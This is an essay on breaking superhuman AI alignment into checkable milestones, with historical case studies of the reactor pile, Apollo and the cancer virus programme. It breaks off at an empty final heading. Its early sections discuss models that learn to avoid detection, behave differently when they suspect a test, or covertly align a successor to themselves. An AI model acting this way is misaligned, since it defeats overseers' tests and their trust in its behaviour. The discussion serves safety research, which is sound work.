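# Breaking the goal of aligning superhuman AI into milestones that can be checked

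## Why progress on aligning superhuman AI is hard to check

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to get a failing test to pass, the assistant can make the error message disappear by fixing the program or by deleting the test, but only the fix does what the programmer meant. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts, so people cannot reliably judge its work unaided. In some narrow fields, machines overtook the experts years ago. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won a game, but there is no equally clear way to tell whether a research plan or a new method for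 training AI is good.

Several AI developers have said that they will align AI that is superhuman across most fields. In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to do this, a goal that Jan Leike, then one of the effort's two leaders, discussed in AXRP's *24* (2023). Governments have pursued goals this broad before, often through a mission programme, which is a large, centrally funded effort to reach one declared goal. The standard example is Apollo, which aimed to land people on the Moon and bring them home. Its engineers could not try a Moon landing until nearly everything else worked, so they needed milestones, intermediate results stated in advance that should show progress toward the final goal. One milestone was docking two spacecraft in Earth orbit. A pass mark is the measured value at which a milestone counts as reached, such as 150 seconds of steady burning for a rocket engine on a test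 stand. A gate is a milestone that the programme must pass before it may take the next step. The engine test is a gate if the director will not put a crew on the rocket until the engine has burned steadily for 150 seconds.

Many milestones rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for what pupils understand. They work fairly well until a school's funding depends on them. Teachers then start drilling old exam papers, and marks rise faster than understanding. Measures tend to lose their value once people or systems optimise for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

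Training an AI model is a form of optimisation, so the law applies especially strongly there. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes one version in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Developers build environments that penalise bad behaviour and train models in them until the bad behaviour goes away. This could produce a well-behaved model, or one that still chases reward and has become better at avoiding detection. The count of violations would fall in both cases.

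### Why nobody can run the final test

For alignment, the equivalent of a Moon landing would be to build a broadly superhuman system, give it real work and see whether it does what people intend. Nobody has built such a system. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode", because researchers could read and understand what their models produced. They may not be able to do so for long. In a 2026 interview with Patel, published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

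Researchers are testing the models they have, and Leike regards automated auditing as the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. An auditing model is given a scenario, such as one where the model being tested is a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better than Sonnet 4.5, from September, which did a lot better than the Claude models from that May. This trend is evidence about Claude, but it may not be evidence about superhuman AI. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) warns against treating aligning current models and aligning superintelligence as the same problem. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the situation to developing human medicine by experimenting only on lab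 mice.

Even if the system were built, people might not be able to evaluate its work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) how this would disrupt the way researchers correct models. At present a person can read a transcript, see what went wrong, change the training and look again. This stops working once the work is too complex to follow, because nobody has a reliable answer to compare it with. Leike compares this to improving a score on an evaluation that researchers can neither inspect nor fully trust.

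A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture, which Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants. Leike offers partial evidence on how much this distorts current results. His colleagues found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more prone to suspect a test. After they removed it, the model suspected tests less and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if it had behaved well only because it suspected a test. This is reassuring about one model, but Leike did not extend the conclusion to other companies' systems.

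Finally, a failed trial might be the last one. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic statement of this problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote of the "first critical try". He argues that engineers usually find simple, robust solutions after decades of things going wrong, and that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would not leave them that much time, though he does not claim that alignment is impossible.

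Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would suffice, disagrees. In remarks quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hubinger replied that he also doubts one model could take over directly, but he fears that a misaligned model will help design its successor and quietly align that successor to itself. Garriga-Alonso answered that the previous, trusted model would have plenty of time to examine the suspect one. If he is right, developers can learn from every new release as a small full-scale trial. But such a trial can fail without anyone noticing if Hubinger is right, and the apparent successes before it would prove little.

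### A scale made of old problems

How much progress remains depends on how hard the problem is, and researchers disagree widely about that. In mid-2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a graph with a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Computer scientists have worked on it since 1971.) Three curves show how probability is distributed across the scale, and one of them represents Anthropic's view.

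The marks reflect amounts of work on only part of the scale. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) gives rough numbers for them, mostly obtained by asking AI models for estimates. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP had received only 3,000 to 6,000, fewer than the steam engine, and remained unsolved in March 2026 because it seemed to need ideas that nobody had. By the same rough accounting, alignment had received between 3,600 and 27,000. Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of several, Apollo still took far more work than steam engine safety or P versus NP had received. Money and staff are therefore sensible things to track if alignment resembles Apollo, but they show very little about progress if it resembles P versus NP.

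In a November 2025 post, Hubinger used Olah's graph to discuss how hard alignment might be. If all that remains is to train away problems that are easy to detect in a model's behaviour, he places the difficulty between trivial and the steam engine, and expects the field to cope. But he worries that researchers have little evidence to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo program. He doubts that alignment is quite as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close. He considers current models pretty well aligned, but this could be true whether alignment is easy or hard, because by his account the hard parts have yet to arrive.

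He supports this by revisiting his early 2024 list of three ways training might produce a misaligned system, each with a rough chance of ending in catastrophe. He had given 5–10% to misalignment that arises just from training a model to predict text, and he cut this to 1–5% after much larger models mostly did not show it. He had given 10–15% to the possibility that training with rewards brings out a misaligned persona. This did happen, but it was easy to spot because the models wrote out their bad reasoning where researchers could read it. He had given the largest figure, 20–25%, to heavy reward-based training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps with almost any assignment. Developers had done little training of that kind, so the lack of disasters from it was not reassuring.

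Opinion has not converged since. In mid-2026, Christiano gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. That August, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution (transcribed in gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky proposed that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

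The dispute affects how milestones should be set, because a result that is strong evidence of progress at one level of difficulty can be no evidence at the next. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands Olah's scale, asks which technique would be enough at each level. On the lowest three, training with feedback from people or other AI models is enough, and a falling rate of bad behaviour in tests is a good milestone. Above these levels, on this view, a system that understands its situation and earns flawless ratings from human judges has probably learned to produce whatever judges approve of, so tests of behaviour no longer separate good systems from bad ones. A useful milestone would then have to show that overseers with AI assistance catch faults that unaided people miss, or that tools for examining a model's internal workings reveal deception that its behaviour hides.

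In the most difficult scenarios where alignment is still possible, AI systems change abruptly as they grow more capable, and nobody can safely experiment on them. The best available milestone may then be a written forecast of a model's behavior, made before training, that proves correct afterwards. If alignment is impossible, the useful result is convincing evidence of failure. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic describes gathering such evidence as its task in its most pessimistic scenario, so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous systems.

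### What a pass is worth

Whether a milestone is strong or weak depends partly on how often off-track programmes pass it. If a programme has a 30% chance of being on track, and on-track programmes pass the milestone 90% of the time, a pass should raise the 30% much more when off-track programmes rarely pass than when they pass almost as often.

Suppose that 30 of 100 programmes are on track, and that 27 of those pass a milestone check. If off-track programmes pass 60% of the time, 42 of the other 70 pass as well. Only 27 of the 69 passes then come from on-track programmes, so a pass raises the chance that a programme is on track from 30% to about 39%. If off-track programmes pass only 10% of the time, there are 7 false passes instead of 42, and a pass raises the chance to about 79%.

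| How often off-track programmes pass | Chance of being on track after a pass | Chance of being on track after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

A milestone in the bottom row is useless. Anthropic warned of this possibility when it said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Because of Goodhart's law, a test can start in the top row and move toward the bottom as developers train against it, even though the pass mark stays the same.

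Evidence from repeated weak passes builds slowly. Three passes at the 60% milestone raise the chance to about 59%, and it takes six to raise it above what a single pass at the 10% milestone gives. These figures assume that the tests err independently. If the tests all miss the same flaws, the later passes add almost nothing. Failing the 60% milestone cuts the chance from 30% to about 10%, so a mediocre test can still be useful if somebody acts on a failure.

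It is hard to find out how often off-track programmes pass. Alignment researchers have one partial method, called model organisms, in which they deliberately give a model a known misalignment, then check whether a detection method finds it or a training method removes it. Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for future training methods will have to come from trials like these. The trials yield a real error rate, but only for planted faults in models that people can still understand. Experiments on weaker models cannot establish whether that rate holds for a superhuman system.

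### Four questions for every programme

The same questions apply to a weapons project, a medical campaign and an AI laboratory.

1. What did the programme measure? An announcement may describe the goal and the measurement in the same words, so it pays to look for the quantity, the unit and the pass mark.
2. What tied the measure to the goal? The link may be a law of physics, a long statistical record or little more than hope. Some AI developers now write theirs out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
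3. Who graded the result? A team that marks its own work can choose which run to report or adjust the pass mark late, and either habit lets more off-track programmes through.
4. What followed a miss? If the people in charge delayed the next step, changed the method or stopped, the milestone did its work. If the money and the schedule carried on as before, it was never a gate, whatever the plan called it.

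## The atomic bomb and the Moon landing, 1942–1969

In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University wanted to build the first nuclear reactor but had far too little pure uranium and graphite. The physicists could only build small versions that could not run, and had to work out from those whether a large one would. They had a measure for this, and physics determined how it related to the goal of a working reactor.

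A neutron that hits a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. But only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting and captures far fewer slow ones. Fermi's group therefore spread lumps of uranium through a stack of graphite, which slows neutrons and absorbs few of them, and called the stack a pile. Armies were interested because a working pile would turn some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, a possible bomb material. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) counts about 90 piles in six countries by the end of 1946.

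The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each neutron already present. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. After a hundred rounds of fission, 100 neutrons would become about 13,000 if k were 1.05, but only 37 if k were 0.99. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, the success of the uranium project depended on whether k could exceed 1 in a practical system.

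A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface. Physicists therefore quoted k for an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutrons escape. If that k is even slightly above 1, a large enough pile built the same way will sustain a chain reaction, because the share of neutrons that leak out shrinks as the pile grows.

### Measuring k before there was a reactor

Fermi's group placed a neutron source at the bottom of a graphite column loaded with uranium and measured how the number of neutrons fell with height. It fell exponentially, by the same fraction for every equal step upward, so they called these columns exponential piles. Leakage through the sides made some decline inevitable, and theory gave the rate. If the number fell faster than leakage alone would cause, k was below 1, and if it fell more slowly, k was above 1 (*Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear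 pile*, 2008).

For a tall square column of width a, the neutron density at height z is proportional to e^(−z/b), where

1/b² = 2π²/a² − B²

The length b is the distance over which the density drops by a factor of about 2.7. The first term on the right is the leakage through the sides. B² is the contribution of the uranium and graphite. It is zero when k is 1, negative when k is lower and positive when k is higher. To a good approximation, k − 1 = M²B², where M² depends on how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. If M² is about 660 square centimetres, which fits Fermi's later figures, b in a column eight feet wide is roughly 43 centimetres when k is 0.87, 55 when k is 1 and 61 when k is 1.04. Physicists could measure differences that large with metal foils that became radioactive when neutrons struck them.

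The table shows k over the first year or so of these experiments. The spring 1942 figure is from Reed, and the others are from the Smyth Report.

| Date | Uranium in the pile | k |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| Spring 1942 | Pressed, heated lumps of oxide without cans | 0.92 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with less than 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
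| Autumn 1942 | Purified oxide with the best graphite | 1.04 |
| Autumn 1942 | Uranium metal | 1.07 |

The records differ slightly. Reed dates the report of 0.87 to March 1942 and gives about 1.09 for the metal pile, while Fermi's own report gives 1.067. Neither difference changes whether the result is above or below 1.

When Fermi reported a k of 0.87, everyone involved agreed that it could go higher, but nobody could promise that it would pass 1. They could still use the shortfall to work out what to fix. They estimated that the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide each lowered k by a few percent, so they got rid of the cans and pressed suppliers for purer material.

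Later work did not entirely wait for k to reach 1, however. In December 1941, when k was still well below 1, Arthur Compton, who led the work on piles, set target dates of October 1942 for a chain reaction and October 1943 for a pilot plutonium plant. His laboratory in Chicago, which Fermi's group joined in 1942, started on the chemistry of plutonium before there was a chain reaction. The chain reaction came about two months late and the pilot plant about one month late.

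### Why the physicists could trust k

According to the Smyth Report, physicists almost completely understood the theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction by the end of 1941. They were unsure of the numbers to put into it and of what industry could supply. The theory also set the pass mark of 1, so nobody could lower it to meet a schedule.

The group checked the method in several ways. Piles with the same arrangement of uranium but different sizes should give the same k for infinite size, so they built some and compared them. They also put paraffin into the uranium lumps to imitate the effect of cooling water. The measured k fell by 1.9%, showing that the method could detect a small known fault. On July 1, 1942, before any pile had passed a k of 1, Compton predicted that purified oxide and graphite could reach 1.04 to 1.05 with the air pumped out. The best oxide piles measured 1.04 that autumn.

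The real check was the full-size pile, which crews began stacking in a squash court at the University of Chicago in November 1942. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) tabulates the readings taken as the pile rose. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron count at its centre. This ratio would have stayed constant if k were exactly 1, and would reach zero when the pile was large enough to sustain a reaction. It was 390 at layer 15, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. Extrapolating these values gave zero at about layer 56. Workers laid the 57th layer on the night of December 1, and the following afternoon the pile sustained a reaction at about half a watt.

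Measurements on the small exponential piles had predicted the critical size well. A spherical pile becomes self-sustaining at a radius of π/B, and the average B² that Fermi derived from those measurements implies 367 centimetres. The actual pile had an effective radius of 355 centimetres. Fermi concluded that the earlier measurements had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004.

An error in that direction did not weaken the case for a reactor, but it could have endangered the builders, because the pile approached the critical point earlier than they had expected. According to the Smyth Report, they kept strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in the pile and removed them once a day to take a reading. Official historians still called the experiment a gamble because it took place in a crowded city, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

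Physicists in Germany and the United States knew from the same theory that they needed to measure how many neutrons graphite absorbs, but the theory could not ensure that they measured it correctly. In January 1941 Walther Bothe got too high a figure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was very hard to obtain, and never achieved a chain reaction. In the United States, Fermi's group measured the absorption of 13 types of graphite.

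### One bomb got a full test

The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos developed two kinds of atomic bomb and fully tested only one before use. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another, forming a mass large enough to explode. Its designers settled on the final design in February 1945 and saw no need to test it, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that the designers were right. They had tested every component, and in experiments with a device called the Dragon they had dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a nearly critical assembly, which started a runaway reaction for a fraction of a second. Carr calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty". The laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) adds that one bomb needed all the purified uranium-235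 in existence. A full test would have used up the weapon, so the designers would have had a strong reason to skip it even if they had been less confident.

Los Alamos had planned a gun for plutonium too. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up extra neutrons and form plutonium-240, which could set off the reaction before the two pieces met. The design looked sound for the first samples, which came from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and contained very little plutonium-240, but the production reactors would not supply plutonium like that. OSTI recounts that measurements on plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the warning, and the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944.

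The alternative was implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. The blast had to press evenly from all sides, and earlier engineering offered little guidance. The laboratory's director and most of its senior scientists thought the step from theory and small experiments to a working bomb was too large to take without a test. If the first bomb failed over Japan, the enemy might also recover the plutonium. The history *Los Alamos* mentions substantial disagreement about the size of the explosion, which could be settled only by setting off a real bomb.

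The scientists rehearsed in May 1945 with 100 tons of ordinary explosives, which also let them calibrate their instruments. On July 16, in the test named Trinity, they set off the plutonium device in the New Mexico desert with a force of about 21,000 tons of TNT. The test used their entire supply of plutonium, which they accepted because theory and component tests covered this design least well.

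### Choosing a route to the Moon

On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". The United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a NASA working group had concluded in February that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen between 1968 and 1971.

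NASA took another year and a half to decide how to do it. Its first plan was direct ascent, in which a giant rocket called Nova would send one complete spacecraft to the lunar surface and back. Many engineers preferred to assemble the craft in Earth orbit from several launches. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for lunar orbit rendezvous, in which two craft would travel to the Moon together. A small lander would go down to the surface and then rejoin the main ship, which would stay in orbit with the fuel and heat shield for the trip home. This would cut the weight landed on the Moon from 150,000 pounds to 7,000, according to Houbolt's figures, quoted in Granath's *Apollo’s Lunar Module Bridged Technological Leap to the Moon*.

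In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors with a nine-page letter in which he acknowledged that its reader might think him a crank. The Houston centre accepted the plan first. In June 1962 Wernher von Braun, whose team built the rockets, surprised his own staff by endorsing it as the most likely to succeed within the decade. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that it left too little spare weight for extra radiation shielding. NASA finalized the choice on November 7, 1962. Its head, James Webb, told Kennedy that studies had taken over a million hours of work and that the choice still rested on judgement, because nobody could prove it right in advance.

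Once NASA had chosen lunar orbit rendezvous, it could list what it had to prove. Two spacecraft would have to meet and dock in orbit around the Moon, though nobody had yet brought two together in space. The lander needed one engine to descend and another, with no backup, to ascend. Crews had to stay healthy for well over a week and be able to spacewalk between the ships if the connecting hatch jammed. On the way home, they had to steer their capsule into the atmosphere at the right angle. Direct ascent would have removed docking from the list but added a much larger rocket.

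### Gemini's ten flights

NASA had already begun Project Gemini, a series of two-person flights in Earth orbit, in the autumn of 1961. Both rendezvous plans required docking, so this work could start before NASA chose between them. American Spacecraft's *Bridging the Technological Gap* lists the skills that NASA could not learn on the ground: rendezvous and docking, working outside the craft, and coping with long flights. NASA also wanted crews to steer to a chosen landing point. Gemini's cost rose from an estimated $350 million to over $1 billion. It made two flights without crews, then ten with crews in 20 months.

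| Flight | Achieved | Went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, March 1965 | Crew changed orbit under their own control | Landed well short of the target |
| Gemini 4, June 1965 | Four days in orbit; first American spacewalk | Crew could not close in on a spent rocket stage; computer failed before re-entry |
| Gemini 5, August 1965 | Eight days in orbit | Power trouble ended a rendezvous exercise; a programming error put the landing over 100 km short |
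| Gemini 7, December 1965 | Fourteen days in orbit | Fuel cells faltered late in the flight |
| Gemini 6, December 1965 | First rendezvous, within a metre of Gemini 7 | Its original target had blown up during launch in October |
| Gemini 8, March 1966 | First docking | Stuck thruster forced an emergency return |
| Gemini 9, June 1966 | Landed within 1 km of the target | Loose cover on the target prevented docking; spacewalker overheated |
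| Gemini 10, July 1966 | Docked, then used the target's engine to reach a second one | First rendezvous used far more fuel than planned |
| Gemini 11, September 1966 | Docked on the first orbit; automatic re-entry | Exhausted spacewalker had to stop early |
| Gemini 12, November 1966 | Over five hours of spacewalks without exhaustion | Radar failed, so the crew finished the rendezvous by hand calculation |

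On Gemini 8, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked with an uncrewed Agena rocket stage, and about half an hour later the joined craft began to roll. They suspected the Agena and undocked, but the fault was in their own ship, which then spun faster, at about one turn per second. Armstrong stopped the spin with the thrusters reserved for re-entry. Mission rules then required them to come home, so Scott could not make his planned spacewalk. The flight showed that docking worked and exposed a fault that could have killed a crew.

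NASA needed astronauts to do useful work outside the spacecraft, but its first spacewalk tested something easier. Edward White floated outside Gemini 4 for about 20 minutes in June 1965, and the objective could have been marked as done, though he had hardly any work to do. When Eugene Cernan tried to reach and put on a jet backpack during Gemini 9, he had nothing to brace against, his heart raced and his visor fogged over. Richard Gordon had similar trouble on Gemini 11. For Gemini 12, NASA added handholds and foot restraints, and Buzz Aldrin rehearsed underwater. With planned rests, he did the kind of task that Cernan and Gordon had struggled with.

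### Testing the whole rocket at once

The Saturn V lunar rocket had three stages. Von Braun's team was used to flying a first stage with dummy upper stages, then adding live stages one at a time as each proved reliable. In September 1963 two engineers told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that a landing within the decade was unlikely at acceptable risk and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. Mueller's superior found their briefing unsatisfactory and, by some accounts, asked them to destroy the material.

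Mueller changed the test plan so that the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and a complete spacecraft on top, an approach NASA called all-up testing. Von Braun's engineers were incredulous but could not find a decisive argument against it. Engineers learn less about any one part when everything flies together, and a failure low in the rocket can end the flight before anything above it is tested. But each flight also tests how the parts affect one another, and a success replaces several partial trials. The engines and stages had also been tested at length on the ground.

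The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on November 9, 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, each of the three stages had a separate failure. NASA's engineers traced the causes, and the third flight carried a crew. Von Braun later agreed that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision.

The worst accident had happened on the ground, during a rehearsal on January 27, 1967. Three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were strapped into an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure, and a fire broke out and killed them in less than a minute. The astronaut Frank Borman, who sat on the review board, said he would have entered the capsule that day without concern. The board called the conditions extremely hazardous and found faults in design, workmanship and quality control.

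No milestone had covered this danger, because the planners considered a test with an unfuelled rocket routine. There had been other warnings about quality. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, had written to the capsule's manufacturer that he was "definitely not satisfied" with its progress. Webb learned of this document only after a senator asked about it in a hearing, and concluded that his own managers had filtered what they told him. NASA ran the accident investigation itself, though with some outside members on the board. After a redesign, the capsule first carried a crew in October 1968.

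For the remaining flights, NASA had a sequence of lettered missions, each adding something new to what the previous one had tested.

| Mission | Test | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| C | Main ship in Earth orbit | Apollo 7, October 1968 |
| D | Main ship and lander in Earth orbit | Apollo 9, March 1969 |
| E | Both craft farther from Earth | Dropped |
| F | Everything except the landing, in lunar orbit | Apollo 10, May 1969 |
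| G | Landing | Apollo 11, July 1969 |

By the summer of 1968, the lander for mission D was so far behind schedule that NASA looked likely to delay the flight until 1969 and miss its end-of-decade deadline for a Moon landing. George Low, who ran the spacecraft office in Houston, proposed sending the main ship into orbit around the Moon without a lander. This would let NASA test navigation, communications and the high-speed return while Grumman finished building the lander. US intelligence thought the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon, although Logsdon finds little direct evidence that this influenced the managers.

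Webb was shocked at first but was then persuaded. He and Mueller let planning begin but withheld approval until Apollo 7 had flown, so the new mission still depended on the result of an earlier one. Apollo 7 met all its objectives. Mueller still warned that the public might see a failed lunar flight as a stunt, and NASA reviewed the plan for two more days in November. Apollo 8 reached lunar orbit on Christmas Eve.

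The change saved months, but it meant Apollo 8 flew without a lander, which the crew of Apollo 13 used as a lifeboat to survive an oxygen tank explosion in 1970. NASA still tested the lander in order, first without a crew in January 1968, then with one in Earth orbit on Apollo 9, and then to within 50,000 feet of the lunar surface on Apollo 10. In August 1968, Low had set July 8, 1969 as the launch date for the first landing attempt, and Apollo 11 launched on July 16.

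### Why these milestones worked

Anyone could recognise when both programmes had succeeded, because they could check whether a chain reaction sustained itself and whether astronauts came back from the Moon. People could lose a few years to a misleading milestone, but they could not go on believing indefinitely that they had succeeded.

Each programme's milestones also depended on its choice of technical approach. Fermi's k was useful because his group had settled on uranium in graphite, and NASA could not finish its list of skills until it had picked a route to the Moon. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a method for superhuman AI, so milestones drawn up for one approach may be of little use for another.

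The quality of the tests also helped. The only way to raise k was to lose fewer neutrons, which was what a reactor required, so Goodhart's law hardly applied. Uranium does not behave differently when it is measured, whereas an AI model might. NASA tested its actual lander in space, and then just above the Moon. Most of the unpleasant surprises came where a trial had left out something important, as with the cyclotron's plutonium and White's easy spacewalk.

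Still, these are two famous successes, and they had advantages besides good milestones. The Soviet Union had the same visible goal of a Moon landing, but infighting and a lack of money held its lunar programme back. At the end of 1965, NASA had 34,300 employees and a contractor workforce of 376,700. It is hard to say how much the milestones contributed, and the economist Richard Nelson later argued that Moon landings are a poor model for other kinds of problem.

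## The war on cancer, 1971 to today

In December 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* told President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the "comprehensive planning that went into putting a man on the moon". *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the advertisement to the circle of Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for years.

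The advertisement suggested conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and in 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution with the same deadline. The date was chosen for the anniversary, not based on any estimate of how long the work would take. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or among scientists publicly called the deadline preposterous.

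In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and on December 23 he signed the National Cancer Act. It set up a programme of cancer centres and expanded the network for clinical trials. According to the National Cancer Institute, Nixon promised at the signing that Congress would provide "whatever is necessary". But The Cancer Letter (1984), a trade newsletter, pointed out that neither the Act nor the expert panel whose report led to it had set specific goals with specific costs.

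### The convergence technique

The institute had by then spent seven years trying to plan one part of cancer research as engineers plan a missile. In the 1950s biologists had shown that viruses cause leukaemia in mice. If a virus also caused human leukaemia, a vaccine might prevent it. In 1964 Congress gave the institute an extra $10 million to pursue this, and its director told three of his staff, including Carl Baker, who later became director, to plan the work. According to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute’s Viruses and Cancer Programs*, the three shut themselves away for three weeks and drew a chart.

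Baker and his colleague Louis Carrese called the method the convergence technique. They adapted it from the network charts that managers had used for the Polaris missile, in which an arrow runs from each task to the tasks that need its result. The planners specified the final objective, compared possible approaches and chose the most promising. They then worked out which pieces of research depended on which others, and what staff, equipment and money each piece needed. They added gates to the chart, which they called decision points, each with criteria and a list of the information needed to judge whether they had been met. A later version for cancer drugs added points where managers had to ask whether the chart itself was still right. Unlike missile planners, Carrese and Baker avoided setting precise completion times for each project. *The Convergence Technique* (1967) attributes this choice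 to the nature of research.

The logic of the steps was already clear in 1963, when Ray Bryan, chair of the institute's task force on human cancer viruses, reported on its work. Researchers looking for a leukaemia virus had to detect a candidate in human tissue and grow it in the laboratory before they could test whether it caused tumours and whether it was responsible for the human disease. The 1964 plan added a vaccine as the last step. The whole plan depended on the explicit assumption that at least one virus was indispensable to at least one kind of human leukaemia and remained in the patient's body.

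This resembles NASA's list of skills for a Moon landing, except that NASA knew its target existed. The virus researchers also had no measure of progress like Fermi's k. Fermi's group could tell from a k of 0.87 roughly how far they had to go, whereas a year without finding a virus could mean that the virus was hard to grow or that it did not exist. Bryan recognised this difficulty and wrote that the failure of a substantial effort after a few years would not prove that human leukaemia had no viral cause, but should lead the institute to reconsider its approach.

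Early results were encouraging but hard to interpret. By 1964 researchers had seen particles resembling a mouse leukaemia virus in the blood plasma of 8 of more than 50 children with acute leukaemia, and in none of 86 healthy people. But when a contractor checked 102 cell cultures and virus stocks from various laboratories, about a quarter were contaminated. In another experiment, monkeys injected with human lymphoma cells developed diseased bone marrow, but the experimenter then found marrow that looked the same in monkeys that had received no injection.

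The day after Nixon signed the Act, the journal *Science* published a long news article on the programme, *Special Virus Cancer Program*. That year, three teams with money from the programme had each announced a probable human cancer virus. Other laboratories in the programme soon concluded that the first, from Houston, was a mouse virus that had got into the culture. A Californian team had grown the second in cats, and rivals called it a cat virus. The third team announced its virus in direct response to the second announcement. The programme's master plan was full of decision points, but the rival groups had not agreed on minimum criteria for announcing a human cancer virus. None of the three viruses became an accepted cause of human cancer.

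### The Zinder report

By then the annual budget had grown to $49 million, and many virologists were unhappy. In 1973 the institute's advisory board asked a committee under Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, to review the programme. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) describes the committee's findings.

The committee accepted the science and the amount of money, and thought viruses probably caused some human cancers. Its main complaint was about who decided how to spend the money. The programme had distributed $42 million in one year through only 131 contracts. The people who reviewed those contracts generally held generous ones themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. *Science* had already described the voting on one such panel, where an abstention counted as a yes and anyone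 voting no had to justify it in writing.

The committee also thought that the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funding kept growing, so that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself". The chart had not prevented this. A decision point can stop a project only if the people judging it are willing to say that it has failed to meet the criteria, and many of these judges stood to lose money by saying so.

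The committee recommended ending every existing contract within three years and opening the programme to competition, with review groups made up mostly of outsiders. The advisory board agreed and appointed some of its members to oversee the changes.

Academic scientists had their own stake in the matter, since most of them relied on grants, which left them free to choose their own problems. Baker thought they undervalued the duller work of supplying clean cell cultures, standard viruses and healthy laboratory animals. The Zinder committee largely agreed. It wanted to keep the supply service and open it to all qualified scientists, and it accepted that much development and screening work was essential but could never win a grant. The production of a thousand virus-free mice can be planned, but at the task force's first meeting in 1962, Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute had warned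 his colleagues not to suggest that there was a satisfactory system for discovering the unknown.

### What the virus research led to

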